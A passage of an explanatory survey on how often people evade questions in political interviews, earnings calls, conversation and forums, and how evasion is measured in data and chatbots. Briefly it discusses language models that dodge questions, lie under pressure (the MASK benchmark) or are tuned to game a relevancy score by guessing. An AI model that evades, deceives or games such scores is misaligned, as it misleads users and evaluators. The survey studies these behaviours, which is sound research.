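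Ștefan and Nisioi (2026), in *PolERo*, used the same labels on 3,574 responses by five Romanian presidents but excluded compound questions. About 55% of the responses are clear replies, 38% are ambivalent and 7% are clear non-replies. To test the effect of splitting compound questions, they kept only the questions in the American collection that were single from the start. The share of clear replies rose from 30.1% to 36.1%, which closes about 6 points of the 25-point gap between the countries. The rest could come from differences in the presidents, the topics, the journalists or how each team of annotators applied the labels. The American figure also varies within the same project, from 25.6% of responses in one test set to 35.8% in another.

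Ștefan and Nisioi give an example of a response that stays on the topic but shifts to a different point, leaving the question unanswered. A journalist asked whether forests were a matter of national security, and the president replied that they were a matter of "national spirit" and that he was confident things would improve. In the Romanian interviews, only 3.3% of responses shift the focus like this, and another 10.5% ignore the question. Together these make up 13.8% of responses, far below the 37% of interview responses that fall short of a clear reply.

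The setting again seems to make a difference, though its effect is hard to isolate. The Romanian presidents gave clear replies to 63% of the questions in interviews but only 46% of those at press conferences and official declarations. Interviewers asked many more personal questions, which are easier to answer. All 1,904 interview questions also went to Ion Iliescu or Traian Băsescu, the two earliest presidents in the collection, so the difference could be partly due to them. Questions about justice and corruption had the highest rate of open non-replies, at 15%.

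### Political transcripts as training data

Political transcripts are therefore a plausible source of evasive habits. The White House and the Romanian presidency publish theirs online, where anyone collecting web text can find them. It is harder to establish whether a particular model has learned from them. Ștefan and Nisioi tested three models with public weights for contamination, using a method that estimates from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a dataset. The scores ranged from 37% to 45%, below the 80% that marks a clear case. The researchers found too little evidence to conclude that the models were contaminated, but they could not rule out that the models had been trained on the same texts.

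A model trained on these exchanges would learn different rates of dodging for different settings. The share of questions that get a non-answer, *q* in the copying argument, could be nearly 0.9 in a transcript of Prime Minister's Questions and below 0.3 when voters question the same kind of politician. These are upper limits, since some responses without an explicit answer still imply one or give part of it. Many people who ask a chatbot about a policy want to find out where somebody stands, as the voters did in 2001. The closest human equivalent is therefore those voters' exchanges with politicians, who answered nearly three quarters of the questions.

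Counting responses may also exaggerate how much of the text is evasive. Developers train a base model to predict every word, so long answers contribute more to its training than short ones. In the Romanian collection, clear replies average 88 words, ambivalent ones 67 and clear non-replies 40. Clear replies therefore make up 55% of the responses but about 63% of the words. Responses that ignore the question have a median of only 13 words. But general and deflecting answers are as long as clear ones, and they are the kinds of evasion an assistant could most easily pass off as help.

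Transcripts also record how people respond when a politician dodges a question. Neil asked Corbyn about Trident eight times, and an audience member told May that mental health funding was one of the "soundbites" she used whenever people asked about the health service. A model trained on these exchanges gets examples of both evasion and objections to it. None of these studies measured how much of any model's training data consists of political questioning, or whether the habits of political questioning carry over to conversations where the speaker isn't running for office.

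## How often answers miss the question in earnings calls, forums and chat data

Researchers have also counted non-answers outside political interviews, among company managers, people chatting over dinner and strangers on internet forums. Many of these people have no reason to avoid the question, so a high rate of non-answers doesn't always mean that people are being evasive.

### Earnings calls

A publicly traded company usually holds an earnings call after publishing its quarterly results. Its managers present the figures and then take questions, mainly from analysts, who forecast the company's profits for investors.

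Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019), in *Non-answers during conference calls*, searched the transcripts of calls by American companies between 2002 and 2015 for phrases that signal a non-answer. About 11% of some 2 million responses contained one. The average barely changed over the 14 years, and industries differed little, from 9% in energy and materials to 13% in health care and telecommunications. The non-answers came in three types:

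- Refusing to say, as in "we do not disclose those numbers" (8.2% of responses).
- Being unable to say, as in "I do not know" (3.6%).
- Putting the answer off until after the call, as in "we could take that off-line" (0.2%).

The first two types are hard to tell apart. Gow and colleagues count "I can't give you any specifics" as an inability, but a manager who says it may know the specifics. The third type is rare because a US regulation aims to stop companies from telling selected investors things they haven't told everyone else.

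Managers give more non-answers when an answer could help a rival or expose the company to a lawsuit. Gow and colleagues compared questions within the same call, so differences between companies can't explain the pattern. Questions that named a product or another organisation were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a non-answer, and the gap was wider where competition was stronger. Questions about future financial performance were about 6 points more likely to get one. Companies that were about to raise money answered more questions overall but became more guarded about future performance, probably because investors can sue over forecasts that turn out wrong.

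*What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* (Overfelt, 2021) describes how Rodney Sacks, chief executive of the energy drink company Monster, answered a question about a big new competitor. He said that Monster had short-term and long-term plans but that it would be "inappropriate" to disclose them. This is frustrating for an analyst, but Sacks had a good reason to say no more, since his competitors could hear the answer too.

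How an analyst asks a question also affects whether it gets an answer. Overfelt reports that executives give more non-answers when a question is negative, uncertain or complex, such as one that brings up the company's failures or has four parts. A later study with a different method also found more non-answers to negative questions, but fewer to questions about something uncertain. The evidence for an effect of negative tone therefore looks stronger than the evidence for an effect of uncertainty.

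### What a phrase search misses

The search behind the 11% figure often misclassifies individual responses. Gow and colleagues had people label 1,796 responses, wrote search patterns based on 1,296 of them, and tested the patterns on the other 500. Their reported accuracy figures imply that the labelers found non-answers in 71 of those 500 responses, or 14%. The patterns flagged 95 responses, but only 56 of those were among the 71. One false alarm occurred when a manager invited a colleague to answer by saying "Ray, I don't know if you want to provide any additional color". The patterns also missed "We are not at liberty to share that right now", because "share" was not on the list of verbs for disclosing information.

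The test had 39 false alarms and 15 misses. If the same proportions held for all 2 million responses, the true rate of explicit non-answers would be about 8%.

But 11% is probably too low for all kinds of non-answers combined. The search patterns don't compare the response with the question, so they can't detect an answer to a different question. Gow and colleagues give the example of Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, who was asked why Adobe's traditional software cost more in Australia and kept talking about the importance of Creative Cloud, another Adobe product. The patterns can also miss a vague answer if the speaker doesn't refuse, plead ignorance or promise to call back. In January 2021 a journalist asked Gary Chase, then Delta's interim co-chief financial officer, how many passengers the airline had banned in the previous week for refusing to wear masks. "A number," he said.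 "Not a huge number, but a number."

Software that reads both the question and the response should be able to find some of these dodges. Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025), in *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*, gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, 107,564 exchanges from the calls of companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms between 2019 and 2024. Each exchange was a complete conversation between one analyst and the managers. GPT-4 found at least one non-answer in 15,645 of them, or 14.5%. It sorted the non-answers as follows:

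| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Lack of information | 6,895 |
| Promise to return to the question later | 4,465 |
| Refusal without a reason | 2,546 |
| Irrelevant answer | 1,588 |
| Legal reasons | 401 |

Only the irrelevant answers are clearly dodges. They make up about a tenth of the non-answers and occur in at most 1.5% of the exchanges. This suggests that managers who don't answer a question usually say so, which makes earnings calls a much better source of refusals and abstentions than of dodges.

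That conclusion depends on how well GPT-4 recognises a dodge. Its instructions described an irrelevant answer as one in which managers rambled on with nonsense to avoid the question. Narayen's reply was about Adobe's products and presumably made sense, so it might not have met that description. The classifications also depend on the model. Given the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.3 found only 622 promises to return to a question, about a seventh of GPT-4's count. Llama agreed on about 60% of the exchanges in which GPT-4 found a non-answer. The two models found similar numbers of irrelevant answers (1,588 and 1,872), but not necessarily in the same exchanges.

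The 14.5% is also a share of exchanges, and an analyst may ask several questions in one exchange. The share of individual questions that went unanswered is therefore probably lower.

### The wording of non-answers and their cost

Open non-answers are so formulaic that a list of short phrases can find many of them. In *Let Me Get Back to You*, Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking (2023) trained a program on labelled questions and answers and identified 1,364 three-word phrases that signal a non-answer. Wöbbeking's summary for the Halle Institute for Economic Research, *Analysis of earnings calls*, gives the examples "I don't know", "an interesting question" and "back to you".

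Some of this is boilerplate. A manager can say "that's an interesting question" about anything and may then answer it in full, so the phrase is only weak evidence of a non-answer. Because such phrases recur across companies and topics, a model trained to predict text has many chances to learn them. It could learn the wording of a polite refusal without learning anything about the business reasons behind it.

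The team in Halle then searched for the phrases in about 1.2 million answers that managers of S&P 500 companies gave between 2002 and 2019. After calls with more non-answers, the company's shares did worse than those of comparable companies that had communicated clearly. Investors also paid more to insure themselves against a further fall.

The institute goes further in its headline, claiming that blathering managers harm their company. That may be true, but managers also have more reason to avoid questions when business is going badly, which lowers the share price by itself. The comparison shows that investors treat calls full of non-answers as bad news, but it is weaker evidence that the same company would have done better if its managers had answered.

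Analysts' forecasts also tend to be less accurate when calls contain more non-answers. Liang and Carrasco Kind found that about 1.4 additional non-answers in a call were associated with an increase in forecast errors equal to 11% of the average error. Among the types of non-answer, only refusals without a reason were clearly associated with all three of their measures: the size of the errors, disagreement among analysts and analysts' overall uncertainty. Irrelevant answers had at most a weak association with the size of the errors. Analysts may pay less attention to a dodge than to a refusal, or GPT-4's label for irrelevant answers may have been too unreliable to show an effect.

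### Ordinary conversation

To judge whether managers or politicians are unusually evasive, we need to know how often people answer questions when little is at stake. *An overview of the question–response system in American English conversation* (Stivers, 2010) analysed 328 questions from video recordings of everyday conversations in Southern California. People answered 76% of the questions, gave some other response to 19%, and no response to 5%.

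Different definitions could easily explain why people chatting with each other appear to give more non-answers than executives do (19% compared with 11%). Stivers wanted the category of answers to be as clean as possible, so "maybe", "probably" and indirect answers all counted as non-answers. In one recording, a visitor asks his host, who is staying near the former home of the basketball player Dennis Rodman, whether he has seen Rodman. The host replies, "He sold his place." Stivers counts this as a non-answer, although the visitor can easily infer that the answer is no and a search for phrases of refusal would not flag it.

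The questions were also easier than the ones analysts ask. Only 43% were mainly requests for information. Another 31% were requests for someone to repeat or clarify what they had just said, and 21% were requests for confirmation. In one exchange, a man told a woman that boxing training cost 69 dollars, she asked whether he meant per month, and he nodded. People answered 80% of yes/no questions like this one, but only 68% of questions with words such as "what" or "why", which usually take more effort to answer.

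Stivers's study was part of a project that applied the same coding scheme to ten languages, and the results varied. In Korean, people answered 52% of 326 questions, gave another kind of response to 33% and did not respond to 15%, according to figures quoted in *Characterizing the Response Space of Questions* (Ginzburg, Yusupujiang and colleagues, 2019). *The question-response system in Mandarin conversation* later used the scheme on 403 questions and found that people answered 81%. These samples are small and come from different conversations, so we can't conclude from them that Korean speakers are less forthcoming than Mandarin speakers. Answers were still the most common response in all three languages, but a baseline for "ordinary conversation" could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%, depending on the study chosen.

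A response that doesn't answer a question is often an attempt to answer it properly. Ginzburg and colleagues classified 506 question-and-response pairs from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. About 61% of the responses were direct answers and 8% were indirect ones. Another 8% asked for clarification, often with just "What?", and nearly 2% asked for information the responder needed before answering. In one example, someone offers to push an object round, and the other person asks, in response, whether it is really disturbing the person who offered. The second person needs to know this before accepting or declining the offer.

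Only 4% of the responses ignored the question, and 2% changed the subject or otherwise showed that the speaker didn't want to answer. Another 4% were some form of "I don't know". People can ignore a question without meaning to dodge it. During a game of Monopoly, a player asks whether she ever got a complete set, and her child, probably more interested in buying Fleet Street, asks how much she wants for it.

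About 6% of the responses in British conversation look like possible dodges, counting only those that ignored the question or changed the subject. That is a quarter of the 24% rate of unanswered questions in Stivers's study, although the two studies used different recordings. Sorting responses into these categories also takes judgment. Two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.65 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), and Ginzburg and colleagues left about ten responses unresolved because they were ambiguous.

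People answer even more often when they work on a task together. Ginzburg and colleagues also examined tutorials about electronics and conversations in which one person gives another directions on a map. Direct and indirect answers made up about 90% of the responses in the tutorials and 84% in the map conversations. Changes of subject were rarer, at about 1% in both. Someone who asks a chatbot how to wire a circuit is in much the same position as the tutorial students, and a model that copied the tutors would be quite direct.

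### Forums

Forum threads also resemble questions to a chatbot, because a stranger writes a question and hopes for a useful explanation. In *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, Xu, Li and Choi (2022) studied answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They had crowdworkers check 1,035 answers before analysing how the writers had organised them. The crowdworkers judged that 10% did not properly address the question.

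They also judged that 10% of the answers rejected an assumption in the question. Xu and colleagues excluded these along with the first group, because they wanted only straightforward question-answer pairs. Including questions that made no sense or asked several things at once, the exclusions came to 19%. Quoting 19% as the share of Reddit answers that miss the question would nearly double the real figure, partly by counting people who had helpfully corrected a mistake.

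The 10% could still be too low for the forum as a whole, because Xu and colleagues removed answers with fewer than three sentences or more than fifteen, which excluded 42% of the Reddit answers. This filter would have removed one-line jokes and replies that just told the person to search the web.

Even good forum answers contain a lot besides the answer. In the Reddit answers that passed the check, about 58% of the sentences gave or summarised the answer. The rest were mostly background and examples, but 10% did something else, such as recommending another forum or complaining about the other replies. One person wrote "Good God, the amount of misinformation upvoted is hurting" before answering a question about celibacy in the Catholic Church. That sentence would be a non-answer on its own, but here it is just a side comment in a reply that answers the question.

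Yahoo Answers, a website where anyone could ask or answer a question, looks considerably worse. Hashemi and Zamani (2019), in *ANTIQUE*, built a collection for testing search engines from questions that mostly began with "how" or "why". Workers gave each answer one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reasonable and convincing | 13,067 | 38% |
| 3 | Can be an answer, but not convincing enough | 9,276 | 27% |
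| 2 | Does not answer, or answers unreasonably | 8,754 | 26% |
| 1 | Out of context or makes no sense | 2,914 | 9% |

The bottom two labels cover 34% of the answers. This is not a rate of dodging, or even of non-answers, because label 2 includes answers that address the question directly but give an unreasonable reply.

For 200 test questions, Hashemi and Zamani also added the top results from several programs that searched the whole collection. Some of these answers had been written for other questions, so many were bound to miss the question they were matched with. The test set contains 6,589 of the 34,011 labelled answers. Even if all of them had received a bottom label, which is very unlikely, about 19% of the remaining answers would still have been unacceptable. The unacceptable share among answers written for the question is therefore at least 19%, and probably somewhat below 34%.

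Few of these people had anything to gain by being evasive. Bavelas attributes equivocation to a conflict that arises only when someone has to respond, and nobody on Yahoo Answers had to. Most poor answers on forums probably come from misunderstanding the question, knowing too little, joking or wanting to talk about something related. A model trained on these answers could still learn to miss the question, because the text is the same whatever the writer's motive.

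The Yahoo figures also leave out some of the least helpful threads, because Hashemi and Zamani kept only questions where the asker had chosen a best answer.

Forum text does contain some boilerplate. Automated moderators post the same notice about the rules under many threads, and shoppers sometimes answer a product question by saying they don't know because they bought it as a gift. A base model trained on enough of these replies could reproduce them after a similar question. How many are in its training data depends partly on whether its developers remove repeated text. Neither the Reddit study nor the Yahoo study counts such replies separately.

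### Answers written for a model

Developers can pay people to write better answers than the ones on forums. To train WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, OpenAI took questions from Explain Like I'm Five and paid trained writers to research and answer them. Xu and colleagues checked 100 of these answers in the same way as the Reddit ones. They found that 1% failed to answer the question, compared with 10% on Reddit, and none rejected an assumption in the question.

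That 1% is a single answer in a sample of 100, so the true rate could easily be a few times higher. The contrast is still useful because the questions came from the same forum. Changing who wrote the answers, and under what instructions, seems to have removed most of the misses. OpenAI used answers like these for fine-tuning, so at least in this project, the model had very little opportunity to learn to miss a question by copying its examples.

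WebGPT was one carefully supervised project from 2021, and cheaper methods can produce worse examples. Xu and colleagues also checked 263 pairs from Natural Questions, which matches searches that people typed into Google with paragraphs from Wikipedia. In 15% of these pairs, the paragraph was not a valid answer, usually because it covered only part of a complex question. The Wikipedia editors weren't evading the questions, because they wrote the paragraphs before anyone asked. Pretraining on Wikipedia doesn't pair the paragraphs with the searches, but fine-tuning on these pairs would, and it could teach a model to give responses that are on topic but don't answer the question.

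### Why there is no single rate for training data

The table lists the main figures. The last column is a judgment about motive, which most of these studies did not measure.

| Source of the text | Rate | What it counts | Strategic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls, phrase search | 11% of responses | Phrases of refusal, inability or delay | Often, but openly |
| Earnings calls, GPT-4 | 14.5% of exchanges | At least one non-answer of any kind | Mixed |
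| Earnings calls, GPT-4 | At most 1.5% of exchanges | Irrelevant answers only | Probably |
| American conversation | 24% of questions | No answer, including "maybe", indirect answers and silence | Rarely |
| British conversation | 6% of responses | Ignoring the question or changing the subject | Sometimes |
| Explain Like I'm Five (Reddit) | 10% of answers | Does not properly address the question | Rarely |
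| Yahoo Answers | 34% of labelled answers | Unacceptable answers, including bad ones and some written for other questions | Rarely |
| WebGPT's human writers | 1% of answers | Does not properly address the question | No |

An average of these numbers, with or without the politicians' much higher rates, would be a poor measure of how often people evade questions, because the studies count different things. The 24% for American conversation includes "maybe", which the phrase search on earnings calls would not count, and GPT-4's 14.5% can include an exchange in which a manager answered three questions and refused a fourth.

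Even with better definitions, the overall rate of non-answers would depend on how much of each kind of text a developer uses. Suppose that, by the same definition, 10% of answers on forums and 60% of answers in political interviews were non-answers. If interviews supplied 1% of the question-and-answer pairs and forums the rest, the combined rate would be 10.5%. If interviews supplied 20%, it would be 20%. To estimate the rate for a particular model, we would need to know its mixture of text after its developers had filtered it and removed duplicates.

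Most of the text in these studies comes from settings where people answer the question more often than not, and outside politics and earnings calls, few of the non-answers look deliberate. A model that copied people in the settings most like a request for help would sometimes misunderstand the question or drift off topic, but it would not often evade the question with stock lines such as "we do not disclose those numbers".

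## Measuring non-answers in data and in models

Researchers must apply the same labels to chatbots, politicians and Reddit users to compare how often they dodge questions. People can carefully label a few hundred responses. For larger collections, researchers use software, usually another language model, and its errors can easily be larger than the difference they are trying to measure.

### Nine labels, three classes

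Thomas and colleagues call their scheme for labelling presidential interviews CLARITY. After ChatGPT has split compound questions and their responses into single pairs, human annotators check the pairs against the full exchange and add any question that it missed. They then give each response one of nine labels, and the label determines which of three broader classes the response falls into. Applied to the question about the garage bill, the scheme looks like this:

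| Label | "How much did the repair cost?" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "£640." | Clear reply |
| Implicit | "Well, there goes the £600 we saved for Spain." | Ambivalent |
| Partial | "The parts were £210." | Ambivalent |
| General | "These things are never cheap." | Ambivalent |
| Deflection | "They were so nice, they even washed the car." | Ambivalent |
| Dodging | "Shall we eat out tonight?" | Ambivalent |
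| Declining to answer | "I'd rather not say." | Clear non-reply |
| Claims ignorance | "I don't know, I haven't looked at the bill." | Clear non-reply |
| Clarification | "Do you mean with the new tyres?" | Clear non-reply |

CLARITY's "dodging" label covers only responses that ignore the question. A dodge in the ordinary sense could also be labeled "general" or "deflection". Only the nine labels separate dodges from implied and partial answers, provided annotators can apply them consistently.

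Thomas and colleagues worried that annotators might read only ChatGPT's cleaned-up version of each exchange, so they included 31 examples in which they had altered that version to suggest a wrong label. The annotators still chose the right labels from the original text.

### How far people agree

Three annotators labelled the same 317 responses from the American interviews. Their kappa was 0.644 for the three classes and 0.48 for the nine labels. They hardly ever confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (0.97 for that pair), so nearly all their disagreement involved the ambivalent class. Agreement on "general" versus "implicit" was among the worst of the finer distinctions, at 0.43, and some replies can seem to fit both labels. "These things are never cheap" commits the speaker to nothing, but a husband who knows his wife may take it to mean that the bill was enormous.

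Ștefan and Nisioi got much better agreement with the same labels in Romanian, 0.843 for the classes and 0.678 for the labels. Their exclusion of compound questions may not explain this, since the American annotators agreed about as well on compound questions as on single ones. The Romanian presidents gave clear replies more often, and these are easier to recognise. Even so, the annotators agreed least about "deflection", with a kappa of only 0.364, and the finding that 3.3% of responses in the Romanian interviews shift the focus depends on that label.

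CLARITY leaves out motives, but Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2021) included them in *Did they answer?*, which had crowdworkers read exchanges from US congressional hearings. The crowdworkers judged what the witness did (answered, shifted the topic or didn't answer) and whether the witness's intent was honest. The researchers wanted several people's judgments of each response because they regarded the disagreements as informative. Two people can agree that a witness changed the subject but disagree about whether the witness was being dishonest. Labels that leave out intent avoid that disagreement, which would be even harder to settle if the speaker were a language model.

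### How well software applies the labels

In 2026 Thomas and colleagues ran a competition in which teams built systems to label 237 new responses by American presidents. They scored the systems by macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines precision *P* (the share of the system's labels that are right) with recall *R* (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The best system, from the TeleAI team, scored 0.89 on the three classes and 0.68 on the nine labels. The scoring was fairly generous because a system got credit for matching either of the two people who had annotated each response.

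The first version of the organisers' paper gives a baseline score of 0.68 for both tasks, which would mean that no team beat the baseline on the nine labels. But Tran and Dinh (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, a description of one competing system, report that the final version changed the baselines to 0.82 and 0.57. By those figures, TeleAI beat the baselines by 7 and 11 points.

TeleAI's system predicted one of the nine labels and then looked up which of the three classes that label belonged to. It first separated out open refusals, claims of ignorance and requests for clarification. It rechecked the doubtful ones using examples chosen for the label in question, then sorted everything else among the remaining six labels. This strategy was the most effective in the competition.

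Predicting the fine label first can help a system predict the class, even though the fine label is harder to predict, partly because many mistakes in the fine label still give the right class. For example, a system that labels a general response "implicit" has the wrong label but the right class. Ștefan and Nisioi found that predicting the fine label first also helped nearly every language model they prompted. It did not help four smaller models, which labelled most responses "explicit" or "general".

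Counting dodges requires the fine labels, though, and these systems are worst at some of the labels that matter most. Tran and Dinh's best system found 88% of the claims of ignorance and 75% of the refusals, but only 19% of the responses that ignored the question. It most often mislabeled the rest as implied answers, so a count based on its labels would make the presidents look more forthcoming than they were.

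Another model made a large error in the opposite direction. When Ștefan and Nisioi gave Llama-3.3-70B a few examples of each label, it labelled 79.5% of the American test responses as deflections. Anyone who used these labels without checking them could have wrongly concluded that presidents deflect about four out of five questions.

A high macro-F1 doesn't guarantee an accurate count either. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) describes the system that came second on the three-class task, with a macro-F1 of 0.85. It classifies each response, then checks it again if the model reports low confidence. In a development test with a different model, GLM-4.7, the second check raised macro-F1 from 0.559 to 0.730 but lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 75.3%. About two thirds of the test responses were ambivalent, so the first classification could get most of them right by favouring that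 class, even if it did worse on the other two.

### Labels from several models

In *EvasionBench*, Ma, Lin and Yang (2026) built a much larger collection from earnings calls, with only three levels: direct, intermediate and fully evasive. They first tried five levels, but kappa between annotators stayed below 0.5. With three levels, it rose to about 0.83.

Most of the labels come from language models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash labelled each response independently, and Ma and colleagues kept the label if the two agreed. If they disagreed, those two models and GPT-5.2 each judged which label was more accurate, and the majority decided. The vote is a sensible precaution, although two of the three judges had produced the labels being compared.

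The disputed responses show how much a result can depend on the choice of judge. On the same 3,645 responses, Opus chose "direct" 53% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose "intermediate" 57% of the time. Gemini chose "fully evasive" most often, at 24%. These were the hardest cases, about a sixth of the total, so the models differ less on the rest. But a researcher who used only Opus would report more candor from managers than one who used only GPT-5.2.

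To check the human labels on a separate test set, a second person labelled 100 of the responses and agreed with the first on 89. Kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that we would expect by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

With three equally common labels, chance agreement is about one third, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.835. All but one of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate level. This kappa measures how well two people agreed on 100 responses, not how accurate the models' labels are on the 84,000 training examples.

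Ma and colleagues trained a small classifier on those examples. It reached a macro-F1 of 84.9%, just ahead of Gemini and Opus, and did best on fully evasive responses. That level includes both open refusals, such as "we don't provide that granularity", and unannounced changes of subject, so a classifier can do well on it partly by recognising stock refusal phrases.

The classifier's most common mistake, about half of its errors, was labelling direct answers as intermediate, typically because the manager had hedged. For example, when an analyst asked whether something was still expected to happen, the manager said "We do expect it to occur soon." The human annotator counted this as direct, since it plainly means yes, but the classifier did not. Chatbots hedge a great deal, so a classifier with this weakness would count much of their ordinary caution as evasion.

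*EvasionBench* also can't be used to estimate how often managers are evasive, because Ma and colleagues deliberately included equal numbers of responses at each level. This helps with training a classifier, but it means that a third of the responses are fully evasive by design. In *Detecting Evasive Answers in Financial Q&A*, Al Nuaimi, Marti and colleagues (2025) applied three similar levels to about 4,600 exchanges without balancing them, and only 3% were labeled fully evasive and 27% intermediate. Those figures are rough as well, since the human and model annotators agreed on only 60% of the labels.

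### Recovering the question from the answer

Some methods don't use evasion labels. They assume that a good answer reveals what the question was. If someone says "£640, including the labour", we can guess the question fairly well, but "They were so nice" could follow almost any question.

The political scientists R. Michael Alvarez and Jacob Morrier have tried two versions of this idea on Question Period in the Canadian House of Commons, when members of parliament question the government. *Evaluating the Quality of Answers in Political Q&A Sessions* (Alvarez et al., 2024) measures the quality of an answer by how accurately a model can infer the question from it. The published version, *Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models* (Alvarez and Morrier, 2025), instead measures how easily a model, given the question, can pick out the real answer from a random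 set of candidates.

The model was trained on the parliamentary exchanges themselves, without anyone having to decide what counts as evasive. It converts each question and answer into a vector, a list of numbers, and training brings a question's vector closer to that of its real answer than to those of other answers. Cosine similarity then measures how closely the question and answer vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

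Alvarez and Morrier found that some answers were only weakly connected to their question, but most were at least moderately relevant, and far more relevant than random replies would be. A minister can easily meet this standard, because a reply about the wrong aspect of housing policy is still easy to distinguish from replies about fisheries and defence. Such a reply could score well without containing any of the requested information. The Romanian president's remark that forests were a matter of "national spirit", for example, would be easy to match to a question about forests.

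Al Nuaimi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between questions and answers in earnings calls. The median was 0.80 for fully evasive answers and 0.85 for both direct and intermediate ones. The method therefore detects some blatant changes of subject but can't distinguish an answer from a response that stays on topic while avoiding the question.

They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read each answer and guess the question, then measured how far the guess was from the original. The distance was largest for evasive tactics such as changing the subject or challenging the premise. It was smallest for direct answers and for responses that merely restated something. A small distance doesn't always mean the question was answered, because a response that restates the question also makes it easy to guess.

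### Scores for chatbots

Developers already use a similar method to test assistants that look up documents before responding. Ragas, an open-source toolkit for such tests, has a language model read a response and write *N* questions that it would answer, three by default. It converts those questions and the user's own question into vectors and averages the similarities:

answer relevancy = (1/*N*) Σ cos(*E*ᵢ, *E*ₒ)

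Here *E*ᵢ is the vector of the *i*th generated question and *E*ₒ is the vector of the original question. A response that is incomplete or padded with irrelevant detail should score lower.

Many vague responses would score well on similarity alone, so the model that writes the questions also marks whether the response is noncommittal, meaning evasive, vague or ambiguous. The version in AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* sets the score to zero if the model marks the response as noncommittal every time it generates a question.

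This makes the average hard to interpret. Suppose 20% of an assistant's responses get a zero and the rest score 0.90, for an average of 0.72. Another assistant could have the same average if none of its responses got a zero but all of them were slightly off the point. In *All for law and law for all*, Keisha, Singh and colleagues (2025) used several scores to compare prompts for a legal research assistant. Their custom prompt scored highest on faithfulness to the documents, but a standard prompt seemed to score higher on relevancy. The average alone doesn't show whether the custom prompt led to more noncommittal responses or to responses that strayed further from the question. Reporting the share of zeros separately would help show which.

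The flag also counts an honest "I don't know" as a failure. Ragas leaves factual accuracy out of this score, so a false "£300" would score well as an answer to the question about the garage bill, while a truthful "I haven't looked" would get zero. A developer who tuned an assistant to raise this score would be encouraging it to guess.

There is little evidence about how well the score detects dodges. *ragR* (2026), which presents a version of these tools for the programming language R, compares its relevance scores with human ratings on 30 questions in each of three experiments. The averages were close, for example 0.95 against 1.00 in the first. But in two experiments the annotators rated every answer fully relevant, so there were no dodges to detect.

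Other tests at least score an abstention differently from a response that misses the question. In *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025), a model judge gives 2 points for a correct answer with no irrelevant content and 1 for a useful answer with some. "I don't know" gets 0 and a response that doesn't answer the question gets −1, so admitting ignorance scores higher than a covert non-answer. But two abstentions have the same average score as one useful answer and one dodge.

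Honesty tests also have to account for evasion. MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, pressures a model to lie, for instance by having it speak for a company with something to hide. It compares the model's statement under pressure with its answer to a neutral prompt, and classifies the statement as honest, lying or evasive. Like *TruthfulQA*'s informativeness score, the separate category for evasion stops a model from looking good by evading every question. But the category includes refusals as well as vague replies, so a high evasion rate on MASK doesn't by itself show that a model dodges. Because MASK applies pressure deliberately, the rate is also a poor guide to how models handle everyday questions.

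### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge flags 30% of a chatbot's responses as non-answers. The true rate could be much lower. We need two facts about the judge: its sensitivity *Se*, the share of real non-answers that it flags, and its specificity *Sp*, the share of real answers that it leaves alone. If the true rate is π, the share it flags is

*F* = π·*Se* + (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*)

The first term is the non-answers it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for π gives

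π = (*F* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the true rate is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1), or 20%. If the specificity is only 0.75, the true rate is about 8%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Specificity matters so much because most responses are answers, and any of them could be wrongly flagged as a non-answer.

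Kawada's development test gives the error rates of a real judge, if every response except a clear reply counts as a positive. The version that used GLM-4.7 flagged 186 of the 229 responses that were not clear replies, a sensitivity of 0.81. It correctly did not flag 56 of the 79 clear replies, a specificity of 0.71. These errors had little effect on the overall rate for the presidents, as the judge flagged 68% of responses when the true figure was 74%. But if a chatbot gave clear replies to 90% of questions, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 34% of its responses, and roughly three quarters of the flags would be false alarms.

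The error rates are also uncertain. Specificity was measured on only 79 responses, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.81. If this judge flagged 30% of a chatbot's responses, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 18%, a range too wide to be of much use.

The same formula casts doubt on estimates for earnings calls. In Gow and colleagues' test of 500 responses, the search for stock phrases had a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.91. The search flagged 11% of all responses, and from this the formula gives a true rate of explicit non-answers of about 3%. Scaling the 11% down for false flags and up for misses, at the rates found in the test, gives 8%. The two estimates differ because the search flagged 19% of the test responses, far more than in the whole collection. Scaling assumes that the same share of flags is wrong in both sets, while the formula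 assumes that the same share of real answers is wrongly flagged. We can't tell which estimate is closer without more labelled responses.

To use the correction on a chatbot, researchers need people to label a sample of that chatbot's own responses, because error rates from political interviews may not apply to responses with more hedging, more headings and fewer attacks on the opposition.

### A fair test of a model

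The best way to find out whether training makes a model dodge questions is to put the same questions to people, a base model and the tuned version of that model. Comparing the model with people shows whether it is unusually evasive, and any difference between the two versions shows how tuning changed its evasiveness. If the developer has also kept a copy from between fine-tuning and preference training, testing it would help show which stage was responsible.

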